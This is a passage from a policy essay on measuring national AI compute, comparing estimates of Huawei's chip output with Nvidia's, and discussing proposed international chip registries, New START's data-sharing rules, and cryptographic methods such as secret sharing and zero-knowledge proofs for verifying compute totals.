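McGuire argues that Huawei's low output is evidence that the controls work. Without the best foreign equipment, SMIC can't move beyond an older manufacturing process, so Huawei's chips are worse and scarcer than Nvidia's. To test this, McGuire assumes Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most public estimates. Huawei would still produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

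McGuire's case doesn't depend on the Commerce Department's low estimate. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, which is close to the White House's reported view, it would still be far behind. Exporting three million H200s that year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Later estimates support McGuire on the size of the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. In Senate testimony titled *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American output in 2026. The figures differ partly because Feith compares Huawei with all American chip designers, while Somala and Bye compare it with Nvidia alone.

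The opposing argument is that controls help Huawei grow. Chinese companies that can't buy the chips they want buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei can spend the money on better chips, more production and easier software. *China's routing of Biden in chip war with US* (Fox News, 2026) makes this case, noting that Huawei expects $12 billion in chip revenue in 2026 and has received billions in state grants. That revenue would be about two thirds of what Chinese customers spent on H20s in total. Chinese commentators describe the same effect. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, the analyst Ma Jihua predicts that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch to domestic chips.

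Supporters and critics of the export controls could both cite McGuire's forecast. In it, Huawei's output grows fivefold in two years, which looks like a failure of the controls, but falls by more than half as a percentage of Nvidia's output, which looks like a success. The effect of the controls is the difference between what China makes and what it would have made without them. A registry cannot measure that difference because it counts only chips that exist.

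Officials who want to know whether equipment controls work need a count of chips with Chinese-made dies, separate from the total. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, for a company that was secretly acting for Huawei. If Huawei used these dies in 2025, its output that year reflects a past failure of enforcement and is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

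### Checking the high estimate against China's own total

China's published totals offer a rough check on the estimate of "a few million" chips. At about 0.78 PFLOPS each, two million 910Cs would add 1,560 EFLOPS in a year, or 780 EFLOPS in six months. The industry ministry's total rose by only 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, and that increase also included imported chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

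The reported plan for 600,000 chips fits much better, since it would add about 234 EFLOPS in half a year. The check isn't conclusive, because Huawei could have planned to make most of its chips late in the year, and new chips can go uninstalled for months. But a figure that the Chinese government publishes for its own planning weakens one of the US government's arguments for selling China better chips.

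### Why equal totals are not equal capability

Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using "4x, 10x, as many" because its energy is cheap. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds with a hypothetical about two countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, that each have 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

| Chips | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
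| Newest, most powerful | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Middle tier | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Older or weaker | 650,000 | about 6.5 million |
| All | 1.55 million | about 7 million |

The counts are only illustrative. By Epoch AI's ratings for the GB200 and H20, Huaweiopolis would have at most about 1.5 million H100e. The important difference is that Nvidiana's best chips are close together in a few large data centres, where they can train a new frontier model, while Huaweiopolis has few such chips and has spread them across several clusters.

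The chips in a training run must keep exchanging results. In a server with eight of Nvidia's B200s, the chips can read from their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes per second but send data to one another at only 14.4. A country with weaker chips must divide the work among more of them, so more data must travel over the slower links, and beyond some point adding chips barely helps. Chips in ordinary training wait for one another's results, so slow links mainly make training take longer. ChinaTalk's suggestion that they can even prevent a model from learning properly is probably overstated.

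Totals in H100e also obscure differences in number format. Nvidia's newest chips can calculate about twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and developers increasingly use the 4-bit format. A total that rates every chip at 8 bits leaves out this extra speed.

Memory often matters more than calculating speed for inference, because the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers before it can use them. Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, use the same computing die, but the 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes per second to and from memory and the 950DT can move 4, according to Epoch AI. A registry that recorded only the die's speed would list them as equal.

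ChinaTalk says Huaweiopolis would also be worse at inference, but its example doesn't clearly support that. The H20, which it puts in the country's weakest group, has more memory bandwidth than the H100. If most of the 6.5 million chips were H20s, Huaweiopolis would have several times Nvidiana's total memory bandwidth. It might be unable to train the best new model but still run existing ones for many people.

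Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed developers get. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as the H100, although its rated speed is about 80 per cent as high. 910Cs counted as a million H100 equivalents (H100e) by rated speed would then do the work of about 750,000 H100s.

The CloudMatrix system needs nearly four times as much power as the Nvidia system it matches, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*. China can probably supply that power, which matters less there than in countries with weaker electricity supplies, but each CloudMatrix also needs more than five times as many chips. Three million 910Cs would fill fewer than 8,000 CloudMatrix systems, while McGuire expects Nvidia to make almost 300,000 comparable systems by 2027. The White House officials compared individual systems and left out this difference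 in the number of systems.

### Rules that would depend on the estimates

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Lutnick on 12 December 2025 to question the H200 decision. He called aggregate compute "the single most decisive factor in advanced AI development" and asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January. In a June letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) had urged the Commerce Department to set limits in computing power instead of chips. The United Arab Emirates' reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year would otherwise provide more computing power with each new generation of chips.

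According to ChinaTalk, Moolenaar also proposed in December that the United States keep China's total computing power below 10 per cent of its own. The proposal took account of memory and network speed, but officials would still have needed a total for each country. The five largest American owners held about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would put the limit at 1.4 million or somewhat more. Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million H100e, which was below the limit. Adding smuggled and rented chips would have taken China's total to up to twice the limit, so whether China had exceeded it would have depended as much on which chips officials counted as on the evidence.

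ChinaTalk reports that Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, would allow exports of chips up to 110 per cent as powerful as the best chip China can make at scale. This limit doesn't depend on the national total, but officials would still need a production estimate to decide which chips China can make at scale. If they accepted that China could mass-produce the 910C, the limit would be about 88 per cent of the H200's rated speed, so the bill would not allow H200 exports even under the high estimate that helped to justify them. The limit would be lower still if officials decided that China couldn't mass-produce the 910C.

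### What intelligence agencies have disclosed

In its 2025 annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American spy agencies, judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to overtake the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement is about China's intentions and can't be used to work out how many chips China has.

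President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI ordered a review of intelligence priorities to better detect foreign intelligence threats to American AI and its supplier industries, including semiconductors. This part of the memorandum concerned foreign spying on American companies more than counting foreign chips. A classified annex covered other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

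President Trump's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, recommended that agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also proposed that the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to find places where smugglers might be diverting chips. Such work could easily produce a national estimate for China, but the plan does not give one. The public cannot see what the agencies have counted, how sure they are, or whether their work contributed to either Huawei figure.

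Politicians' public statements often rely on press reports. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on chip smuggling on 3 December 2026 by citing "troubling reports" that advanced chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Four days earlier, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips were in China (Tao).

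### Whether a compute total could be classified

US officials could classify a compute total even if none of the figures behind it were classified. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows them to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together the items reveal an additional "association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the order's normal standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

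Under those standards, the government must own, produce or control the information. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as technological or economic matters related to national security, and an authorised official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

Suppose the Commerce Department had collected 15 reports on large computing clusters, all confidential but unclassified. The total of their figures would show roughly how much computing power American companies could devote to frontier training, which no single report reveals. An official could reasonably call that an additional relationship. The argument is much weaker if the 15 figures are already public, because anyone can add them up.

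Damage would be harder to establish because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of what the largest American companies own, and the order doesn't let officials classify research that a private group produces independently from public sources. An official would have to explain what a foreign government could do with the exact total that it couldn't do with the estimate. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, to prevent embarrassment, or when they have significant doubt about the need.

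For decades, the United States classified its total annual intelligence budget. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, disclosed the totals for 1997 and 1998 but refused to disclose the next one, arguing in court that a series of totals would help foreign governments identify trends. The judge accepted this argument in 1999. Congress later decided that the public interest in disclosure was stronger, and a 2007 law requires the government to disclose the total each year unless the president waives the requirement. Tenet's argument about trends would apply equally to an annual compute total.

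It is unclear how the order would affect the EIA's planned statistics. A classification order from elsewhere in the Energy Department could conflict with the agency's legal right to publish without approval.

Officials could more easily justify classifying an American estimate of China's compute, because it might reveal what intelligence agencies can see. They can also disclose a conclusion without the evidence. Congress heard the figure of 200,000 chips in an open hearing. The public learned of the estimate of "a few million" from an anonymous source, after the president had made the decision that estimate supported.

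## Proposals for an international chip registry and the arms-control model

The two American estimates of Huawei's output could differ so widely because officials had no agreed records to check them against. An international chip registry would provide such records. Researchers have published several designs for one, but governments have not built one. The designs draw on nuclear arms control. For years, the United States and Russia gave each other detailed inventories of their missiles and bombers but published only a few totals.

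### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip's entry would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer would give the chip a unique identifier and record its model and rated speed. The registry would add an owner and location when the chip went to a server maker, and update them when a cloud company bought the server. Sastry and colleagues would require producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer. If a chip turned up in a country under embargo, auditors could trace it to the last registered holder and hold that company liable. When a chip wore out, its owner would report it scrapped. Inspectors would need to see at least some of these chips destroyed, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site.

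Inspectors can check the entries with the kind of bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium:

*expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips*

Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 registered chips and makes none. It imports 40,000, exports 5,000 and scraps 3,000, so it should have 132,000. If inspectors find 129,500, then 2,500 are missing. Chips come in whole units, so every missing one needs an explanation, whereas nuclear inspectors have to allow for errors in weighing plutonium. The expected stock is also the national total, so anyone who can run this check for a whole country learns how many chips it has.

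Counting every chip would take too long, so Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the chips registered there. Suppose a site has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them. An inspector who checks 60 serial numbers at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the owner has moved only 100, the chance falls to about 45 per cent, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Where chips might move between visits, Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and guarded perimeters, for which nuclear treaties offer a precedent.

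The identifier has to be hard to fake. Anyone can copy a printed serial number onto a dummy chip, and Scher and Thiergart don't expect ordinary serial numbers to withstand a determined state. One alternative is to identify each chip by the tiny random differences that arise in manufacturing. Another is to store a secret cryptographic key in each chip, which inspectors can use to confirm its identity. The H100 already has such a key, but it is unclear how well the chip protects it. Someone who extracted the key could use another machine to impersonate the chip.

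A secure key would also make it possible to check a chip's location remotely. Trusted servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from within about 750 km. The servers could confirm that a chip is still in western Europe without revealing its address. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

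### Who would report, and to whom

Sastry and colleagues would track only new, cutting-edge chips destined for AI supercomputers. They want governments to settle several questions before building a registry, including whose privacy the tracking would infringe and how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the records. They suggest that small owners could be exempt. They point out that governments already monitor many private transactions, such as cash payments above $10,000, which American businesses must report.

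Scher and Thiergart propose that owners register the chips they hold, so the registry would cover existing stock as well as new sales. They also describe a separate registry of data centres, including buildings without AI chips that an owner could convert later. They suggest 1 MW as a possible threshold, close to the one in EIA's planned American survey. They equate 1 MW with about 1,000 H100s, which is rather more than Epoch AI's wattage figure implies. Thousands or even tens of thousands of data centres worldwide would have to register.

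Scher and Thiergart give both registries their top rating for feasibility, meaning that no major technical hurdle remains, and estimate that designing and setting them up would take less than a year. They assume that governments have as much political will as the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings, so that estimate is a poor guide to when a registry might open.

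*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. It finds that governments can already inspect sites and analyse trade data. More ambitious tools are much further off. On-chip meters that count operations, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

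*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that puts the main burden on chip makers. It is part of a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. Chip makers would report how many chips they produce, the chips' specifications and who bought them. A second database would track each finished chip's owners, transfers, location and declared use. Inspectors would compare the makers' reports with factory logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies.

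Under this plan, an official could add up the makers' sales by country and have rough national totals before anyone had inspected a data centre. But the totals would depend on which makers took part. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan help define which chips count. If only those four joined, the registry would record China's legal imports but miss the chips that Huawei makes with Chinese dies.

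| Proposal | Who reports | Undeclared chips | Chips already sold | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Makers, sellers and resellers | Checks on factories' equipment and materials | Focus on new chips | Possible exemption for small owners |
| Scher and Thiergart | Owners and data centres | Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Owners declare them | Remote checks that may show only a general location |
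| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Makers, then each owner | Surprise audits and customs seizures | Registration starts at manufacture | Tamper-proof records |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Makers and later holders | Trade data and inspections | Record starts at fabrication | Warning that privacy weakens verification |

None of the four papers settles who could read the national totals. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a tamper-proof database, which would stop people from altering the records but not from copying them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension". An inspector who knows less about a site is less likely to catch a false entry.

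### Undeclared chips and older stock

A registry is less useful if it misses chips, and Sastry and colleagues worry about "ghost chips", which a factory makes without registering them. They consider a secret factory for advanced chips very unlikely because such factories are so difficult to build. A known factory could still understate its output, so they suggest putting instruments on its machines or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, which makes such monitoring practical if their host countries agree.

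Al Ramiah and colleagues propose making unregistered chips hard to use. Customs officers would seize them, and manufacturers would refuse their owners firmware updates. In serious cases, governments might cut off a violator's electricity or internet connection. These measures could work well against a smuggler or a company but would do little against a state that hides its own chips, because that state runs the customs service and the power grid.

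Older chips are a bigger problem, since millions were in use before anyone proposed to track them. Growth partly offsets this by shrinking their share of the total. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a registry that covered every chip sold from the start of that year would have held two thirds of the stock by year's end. After a second year of such growth, it would hold eight ninths. Before subtracting chips that had broken down, the unregistered ninth would still amount to nearly 7 million H100e, more than Google owned at the end of 2025.

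Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start before any treaty exists. They recommend close tracking of H100 resales, and tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, which would leave inspectors fewer places to visit. Owners would still have to declare most of the older stock themselves, and a state that planned to cheat would have a strong incentive to leave some of it out of the first declaration. Later inspections compare each site with what was declared for it, so they might never reveal the omission.

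### What the records offer an attacker or a rival

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues considered what governments should ask developers to report about their AI models, and warned that hardware involves "particularly difficult tradeoffs". A list of sites shows adversaries where to attack, sabotage or spy. A list of chip types and quantities can help hackers plan to steal data from a particular data centre. A leak could also intensify the race between developers. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to especially resist handing over these details, and see little immediate benefit to policymakers from having them.

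Governments already keep comparable secrets about nuclear plants and high-risk chemical factories, but their record is mixed. McKernon and colleagues point to the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management by a group based in China. More staff from more countries would have access to an international registry, and any member state could leak the data.

They recommend that developers report the total speed, in FLOP/s, of the clusters used to train and run their models, but leave out detailed information about the equipment. They also suggest, less firmly, that developers report the number and types of their chips, although this is close to the detail they fear would help hackers.

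A developer's total is of little use to a saboteur, who needs an address. But a rival government that wants to know which country is ahead can add up the totals and hardly needs the addresses. McKernon and colleagues' advice therefore protects the sites much better than it protects the national total.

An attacker can already find the largest campuses, such as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, in satellite images. A stolen registry would add the small and rented sites and show which sites were most valuable. A government planning a strike might learn, for example, that 12 of a country's 300 sites held half its chips. Scher and Thiergart want chips gathered in fewer places, which would make inspections easier but also make each site a more valuable target. They also advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be much harder, but sites elsewhere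 would probably be less well defended.

The effect on a rival is harder to predict. A state that discovers it is far behind might accept limits on everyone's compute because it would give up less than the leader. It might also build as fast as it can before the limits take effect. The leader could become more relaxed about its position or more determined to keep it.

### What New START published and what it kept confidential

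The United States and Russia dealt with a similar problem with nuclear weapons by giving different readers different levels of detail. New START, which they signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other an inventory as of 1 March and 1 September every year. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website, the inventory gave the number of missiles deployed at each base and listed missiles and launchers that were not deployed, with their unique identifiers. Notifications kept it up to date between exchanges. Inspectors visited bases to check the declared numbers. Satellites provided another check, which each side had promised not to obstruct. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out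 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes even this system as cheaper and simpler than the one under the original START treaty of 1991.

| Information | Shared with the other side | Shared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of deployed missiles and bombers, warheads, and launchers | Yes | Either government could publish them |
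| Numbers by type and base | Yes | Each government could publish its own |
| Unique identifiers, coordinates and site diagrams | Yes | Only if both governments agreed |

The United States would give an unclassified version of its own inventory to anyone who asked, and the researcher Hans Kristensen usually put it online. It could not release Russia's inventory, although the original START treaty had allowed this. A chip registry could copy these rules almost word for word. Member states would see each chip's identifier and location, while the public would see a total for each country.

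New START also shows that a total can be useful without being exact. The treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. The two governments preferred a number that inspectors could check to a more accurate one. A chip registry would have to make a similar choice when it used rated speeds to convert different chip models into H100e.

### How the exchange ended

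The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Fortune (2023) reported that American officials said they had offered to keep sending data, but that the United States stopped because Moscow would not send its own. The Arms Control Association quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that "all data exchange, all inspection activities" were suspended. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, promised that Russia would still respect the limits on warheads and deployed missiles and bombers.

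The United States kept publishing its totals for a little longer. In May 2023 the State Department reported 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Russia's column read "Not provided", according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. TASS (2023) reported that the department said it was releasing the figures voluntarily, "in the interest of transparency". *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* gives Russia's last declared totals, for September 2022, as 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers.

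On 1 June the United States announced that it would withhold most notifications too. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called this a lawful response and Russia's suspension invalid. Both sides continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The March 2023 totals appear to be the last that the United States published under the treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*.

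Measures that required more cooperation failed sooner. Inspections can't happen unless a country admits the inspectors, and neither side wanted to send an inventory without getting one back, but a government can publish its own total without anyone's help. By 2023, though, no inspector had checked the numbers for three years. Governments might similarly keep publishing compute totals after an agreement ended, but rivals would have less and less reason to believe them.

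### The size of the American nuclear stockpile

New START's warhead total covered only deployed long-range weapons. Successive American governments separately disclosed, and then withheld, the size of the country's whole stockpile, including warheads in storage.

In May 2010, the Obama administration disclosed that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. Governments were meeting in New York at the time to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton argued that openness was in America's own security interest. The administration hoped that evidence of these reductions would strengthen its case to other countries against the spread of nuclear weapons.

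An older argument for secrecy was that a national total could reveal other sensitive information. The United States published the size of its plutonium inventory in the 1990s, and some officials feared that readers could divide it by the number of warheads to estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs. The estimate would have been crude because the inventory included plutonium outside the stockpile, but the fear was reasonable in principle. A compute total carries the same kind of risk when readers can combine it with figures for imports or electricity.

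In April 2019 the Trump administration refused a request from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, to declassify the size of the US nuclear stockpile in 2018. It said it could not do so "at this time" and gave no reason. The federation objected that nearly a decade of disclosure had done no harm, and that American diplomats would now find it harder to ask Russia and China for openness. The best argument for the refusal is that neither country had ever published the size of its own stockpile, so the United States was getting no information in return.

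The Biden administration reversed the decision in October 2021. It announced that the stockpile had held 3,750 warheads in September 2020, released the figures for the two missing years, and argued that transparency helps non-proliferation and disarmament. It then turned down requests for newer figures until July 2024, when it disclosed 3,748 warheads for September 2023 and gave much the same reason. The same administration both published and withheld the number, which suggests that officials considered it a close decision.

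Withholding the figure had hidden very little. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated a stockpile of about 3,800 warheads, and the true number for 2019 was 3,805. The release did let a rival subtract the 1,419 deployed warheads from a more exact stockpile figure. The result, about 2,300, is roughly how many weapons the United States holds in reserve or for shorter-range use.

### How far the comparison with warheads holds

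The US nuclear stockpile changed by only two warheads between September 2020 and September 2023, so an old figure was almost as useful as a new one. AI compute grows much faster, so a government that withheld its total for two years would hide far more than the United States did by withholding its warhead count.

A small lead also matters less with nuclear weapons than with compute. A country with 1,500 warheads can deter an attack whether its rival has 1,500 or 1,700, and submarines protect part of its arsenal even when the total is public. Extra compute is useful at any level, because its owner can train a larger model or serve more users. New START's totals were also nearly equal, so publishing them embarrassed neither side, whereas a joint table of American and Chinese compute would show one country far ahead of the other.

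Chips belong to companies that compete with one another, so a chip registry would have to protect each company's figures from its rivals as well as each country's total from other states. An inspector from a foreign government might learn both. New START did not have to deal with commercial rivalry, because each government owned all the weapons on its side.

Warheads also stay in known locations. New START barred the United States and Russia from basing these weapons outside their national territory, allowed deployed missiles only at declared bases or on submarines, and limited most journeys between facilities to 30 days. Chips face no such limits, so the parties to a chip treaty would first have to decide whether to count them by owner, location or user.

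A registry also needs a rule for when a chip starts to count. Under New START, a land-based missile counted from the day it first left the factory, and a silo from the day its door was first installed and closed. A chip may pass through three plants in different countries, which make the die, add the memory and build the server. If the registry started counting chips at the server plant, it would miss any smuggled out of the first two.

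New START allowed each side to replace old weapons with new ones as long as it stayed within the limits. The same rule for chips would let a country's computing power grow under a fixed limit on chip numbers, because each new generation is faster. The House Select Committee on China saw this problem in the Emirates' allowance. A treaty would have to limit speed instead of the number of chips, so its members would have to agree on a rating for every new model.

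The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model, because it covers materials that private companies make for commercial use. Chemical companies report to their own governments, which declare the larger plants and national totals for certain chemicals to an international body in The Hague. That body inspects some of the plants and has strict rules for confidential information. Chip companies could report in the same way, with an international body holding the details and other governments seeing much less. But the convention's members don't compete to have the most of these chemicals, so it offers little guidance on whether to reveal national totals of computing power, which would show which country is ahead.

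Britain's nuclear policy comes closer to an answer. In 2010 the British government promised to keep no more than 225 warheads. In 2021 it raised the limit to 260 and announced that it would stop publishing how many were operational, to leave its rivals uncertain. Other countries know the limit but not the actual number, and they have to take Britain's word that it stays within the limit. With chips, a government might be able to prove cryptographically that its total is within a limit without revealing the total.

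## Registries that compute a total without seeing the entries

Cryptography could replace some of the trust that a promise like Britain's warhead limit requires. Firms could add up their chips without revealing how many each one owns, and a government could prove that its national total is below a limit without revealing the total. Researchers have added up company payrolls this way, and others have built a prototype that proves facts about secret warhead records. Hardly anyone has applied these methods to AI compute.

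### Adding up three firms' chips

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The simplest version, additive secret sharing, uses only addition and random numbers.

Suppose firms A, B and C own 30,000, 20,000 and 12,000 AI chips. They agree to keep only the last five digits of every sum, so 130,000 counts as 30,000. Each firm splits its count into three numbers, called shares. Firm A picks 71,204 and 45,918 at random, then sets the third share to 12,878 so that the three add up to 130,000. Each firm keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the other two firms.

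| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum (last five digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chips | 71,204 | 45,918 | 12,878 | 30,000 |
| B's chips | 8,350 | 64,771 | 46,879 | 20,000 |
| C's chips | 90,415 | 33,062 | 88,523 | 12,000 |
| Sum (last five digits) | 69,969 | 43,751 | 48,280 | 62,000 |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums come to 162,000, which wraps around at 100,000 to give 62,000, the correct total. Firm B has seen one of A's shares, 45,918, but A picked that number at random, so B would have been just as likely to see it if A had no chips. Until the firms announce their sums, even B and C together can't work out A's count, because the share that A kept could be any number from 0 to 99,999.

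The firms must make sure in advance that the total will stay below 100,000, since a true total of 120,000 would come out as 20,000. They must also agree whether to count chips by owner or by location, and how to convert different models into H100e. In an ordinary registry an official can correct inconsistent entries afterwards, but here nobody sees them.

### The Boston wage-gap study

Employers in Greater Boston have used a version of this method since the mid-2010s to measure the pay gap between men and women. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study for the Open Data Institute, describes how it began. Local businesses had pledged to share pay data with the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and employers, but feared the legal and commercial risks. Outside organisations asked to hold the data also feared lawsuits. Boston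 University then proposed secure multi-party computation. The first use came two years later, mostly because the university had to win the companies' trust and build a tool they could use with a web browser and a spreadsheet.

The Boston system uses two operators, so the companies don't have to exchange shares with one another. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* (2025) explains that each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to a second organisation, which was the council in the city's study. The second organisation adds up all the companies' random numbers and sends only the sum to the university, which subtracts it from the sum of the disguised totals.

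The Boston Women's Workforce Council (2018) reported that 114 employers took part in 2017, up from 69 the year before. They submitted data on 166,705 employees, about 16 per cent of the area's workforce, during one week in September. The council published averages across all the companies but no individual company's figures. Women earned 76 cents for every dollar men earned, or 71 cents with bonuses. The gap was widest in service jobs, where women earned 57 cents, while women in administrative support earned slightly more than men. Black women earned 52 cents and Hispanic women 49 cents for every dollar a white man earned.

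The 2016 round failed to produce a figure for the pay gap by race, so in 2017 the council added an "unreported" category to the form so that companies would enter every employee. Companies could correct and resubmit their figures while a round was open. After it closed, a mistake was often impossible to undo because nobody could see which company had made it, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, 2018).

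The same team ran into a more awkward problem in March 2018, when nine companies used the system to add up their spending with minority-owned businesses. The software accepted no number above about 4.3 billion, and one company's figure was larger. The team raised the limit during the session without exposing anyone's data, but it had learned that the company's figure was above the original limit. Lapets and colleagues point out that anyone could have inferred this from published earnings reports. A compute registry with a limit set too low could likewise reveal that one firm had an unusually large number of chips.

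The privacy guarantee also made the system harder to improve. Qin, Lapets and colleagues wanted to know whether a redesign had made the website easier to use, but ordinary visitor-tracking tools would have weakened the guarantee, so they had to collect the usage statistics by multi-party computation as well (*From Usability to Secure Computing and Back Again*, 2019).

Massachusetts has since chosen Boston University to build a similar platform for the whole state, where a new law requires employers with at least 100 employees to report pay data. The employers in the city's study were volunteers who wanted the result. A compute registry would need something closer to the state's mandatory reporting, because a company that owns smuggled chips would not volunteer.

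### Sealed figures

Multi-party computation produces an answer once and leaves no record that anyone can check later. Cryptographers use a commitment to create such a record. A government publishes a short string of characters computed from its total. Nobody can work out the total from the string, and the government can't later reveal a different number that matches it.

The string usually comes from a hash function, which turns any message into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. The government has to append a long random number to its total before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could hash every whole number up to 10 million and see which one gave the published code. To open the commitment, the government reveals both the total and the random number, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published code.

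*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a way for a state to commit to a complete list of sites and then reveal them one at a time. Its example is North Korea, which would be reluctant to give the United States a complete list of its nuclear sites because it would also be a list of targets. The scheme divides the country into about 151,000 small squares and hashes the entry for each square, including the empty ones, to produce a code. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one code is left, which North Korean diplomats could bring to the talks on a piece of paper.

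To open one entry, the state reveals it along with one code from each of the 18 levels of pairing. The other side uses these to recompute the final code and confirm that the entry was on the original list, but learns nothing about any other square. If American analysts suspected an undeclared site, they could name its coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared something there. If it hadn't, inspectors would ask to visit.

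This would suit data centres well, since the largest are visible from above. A rival that found a suspicious building in a satellite image could ask the state to open that one square. A state that knew this could happen at any time would have a reason to list its visible sites, but less reason to list 5,000 chips in an ordinary office block.

Cryptographic commitments can become insecure over time. Philippe and colleagues recall that researchers eventually broke SHA-1, once a standard hash function, by producing two different documents with the same hash. A government that could do this before committing to a total could later reveal either of two totals. Philippe and colleagues propose combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does.

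### Proving that a total is below a limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove a statement about a total, it helps to use a commitment that allows addition. In the most common kind, a firm that owns *m* chips picks a random number *r* and publishes

*C = g^m × h^r*

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic rolls over at a very large limit, much as it did at 100,000 in the example with three firms. If two firms' commitments are multiplied together, the exponents add up:

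*C₁ × C₂ = g^(m₁ + m₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)*

Anyone can therefore turn the firms' sealed counts into a sealed total without opening them.

Suppose a treaty limits a country to 5 million H100e and its sealed total is 4 million. The government writes the difference, 1 million, as a 23-digit binary number and seals each digit separately. It then proves that every sealed digit is a zero or a one, and that together they make up the difference between the limit and the sealed total. If the total were 6 million, the difference would be negative, which 23 binary digits cannot represent, so the proof would fail. The rival learns that the total is no more than 5 million but not whether it is 4 million or 400,000.

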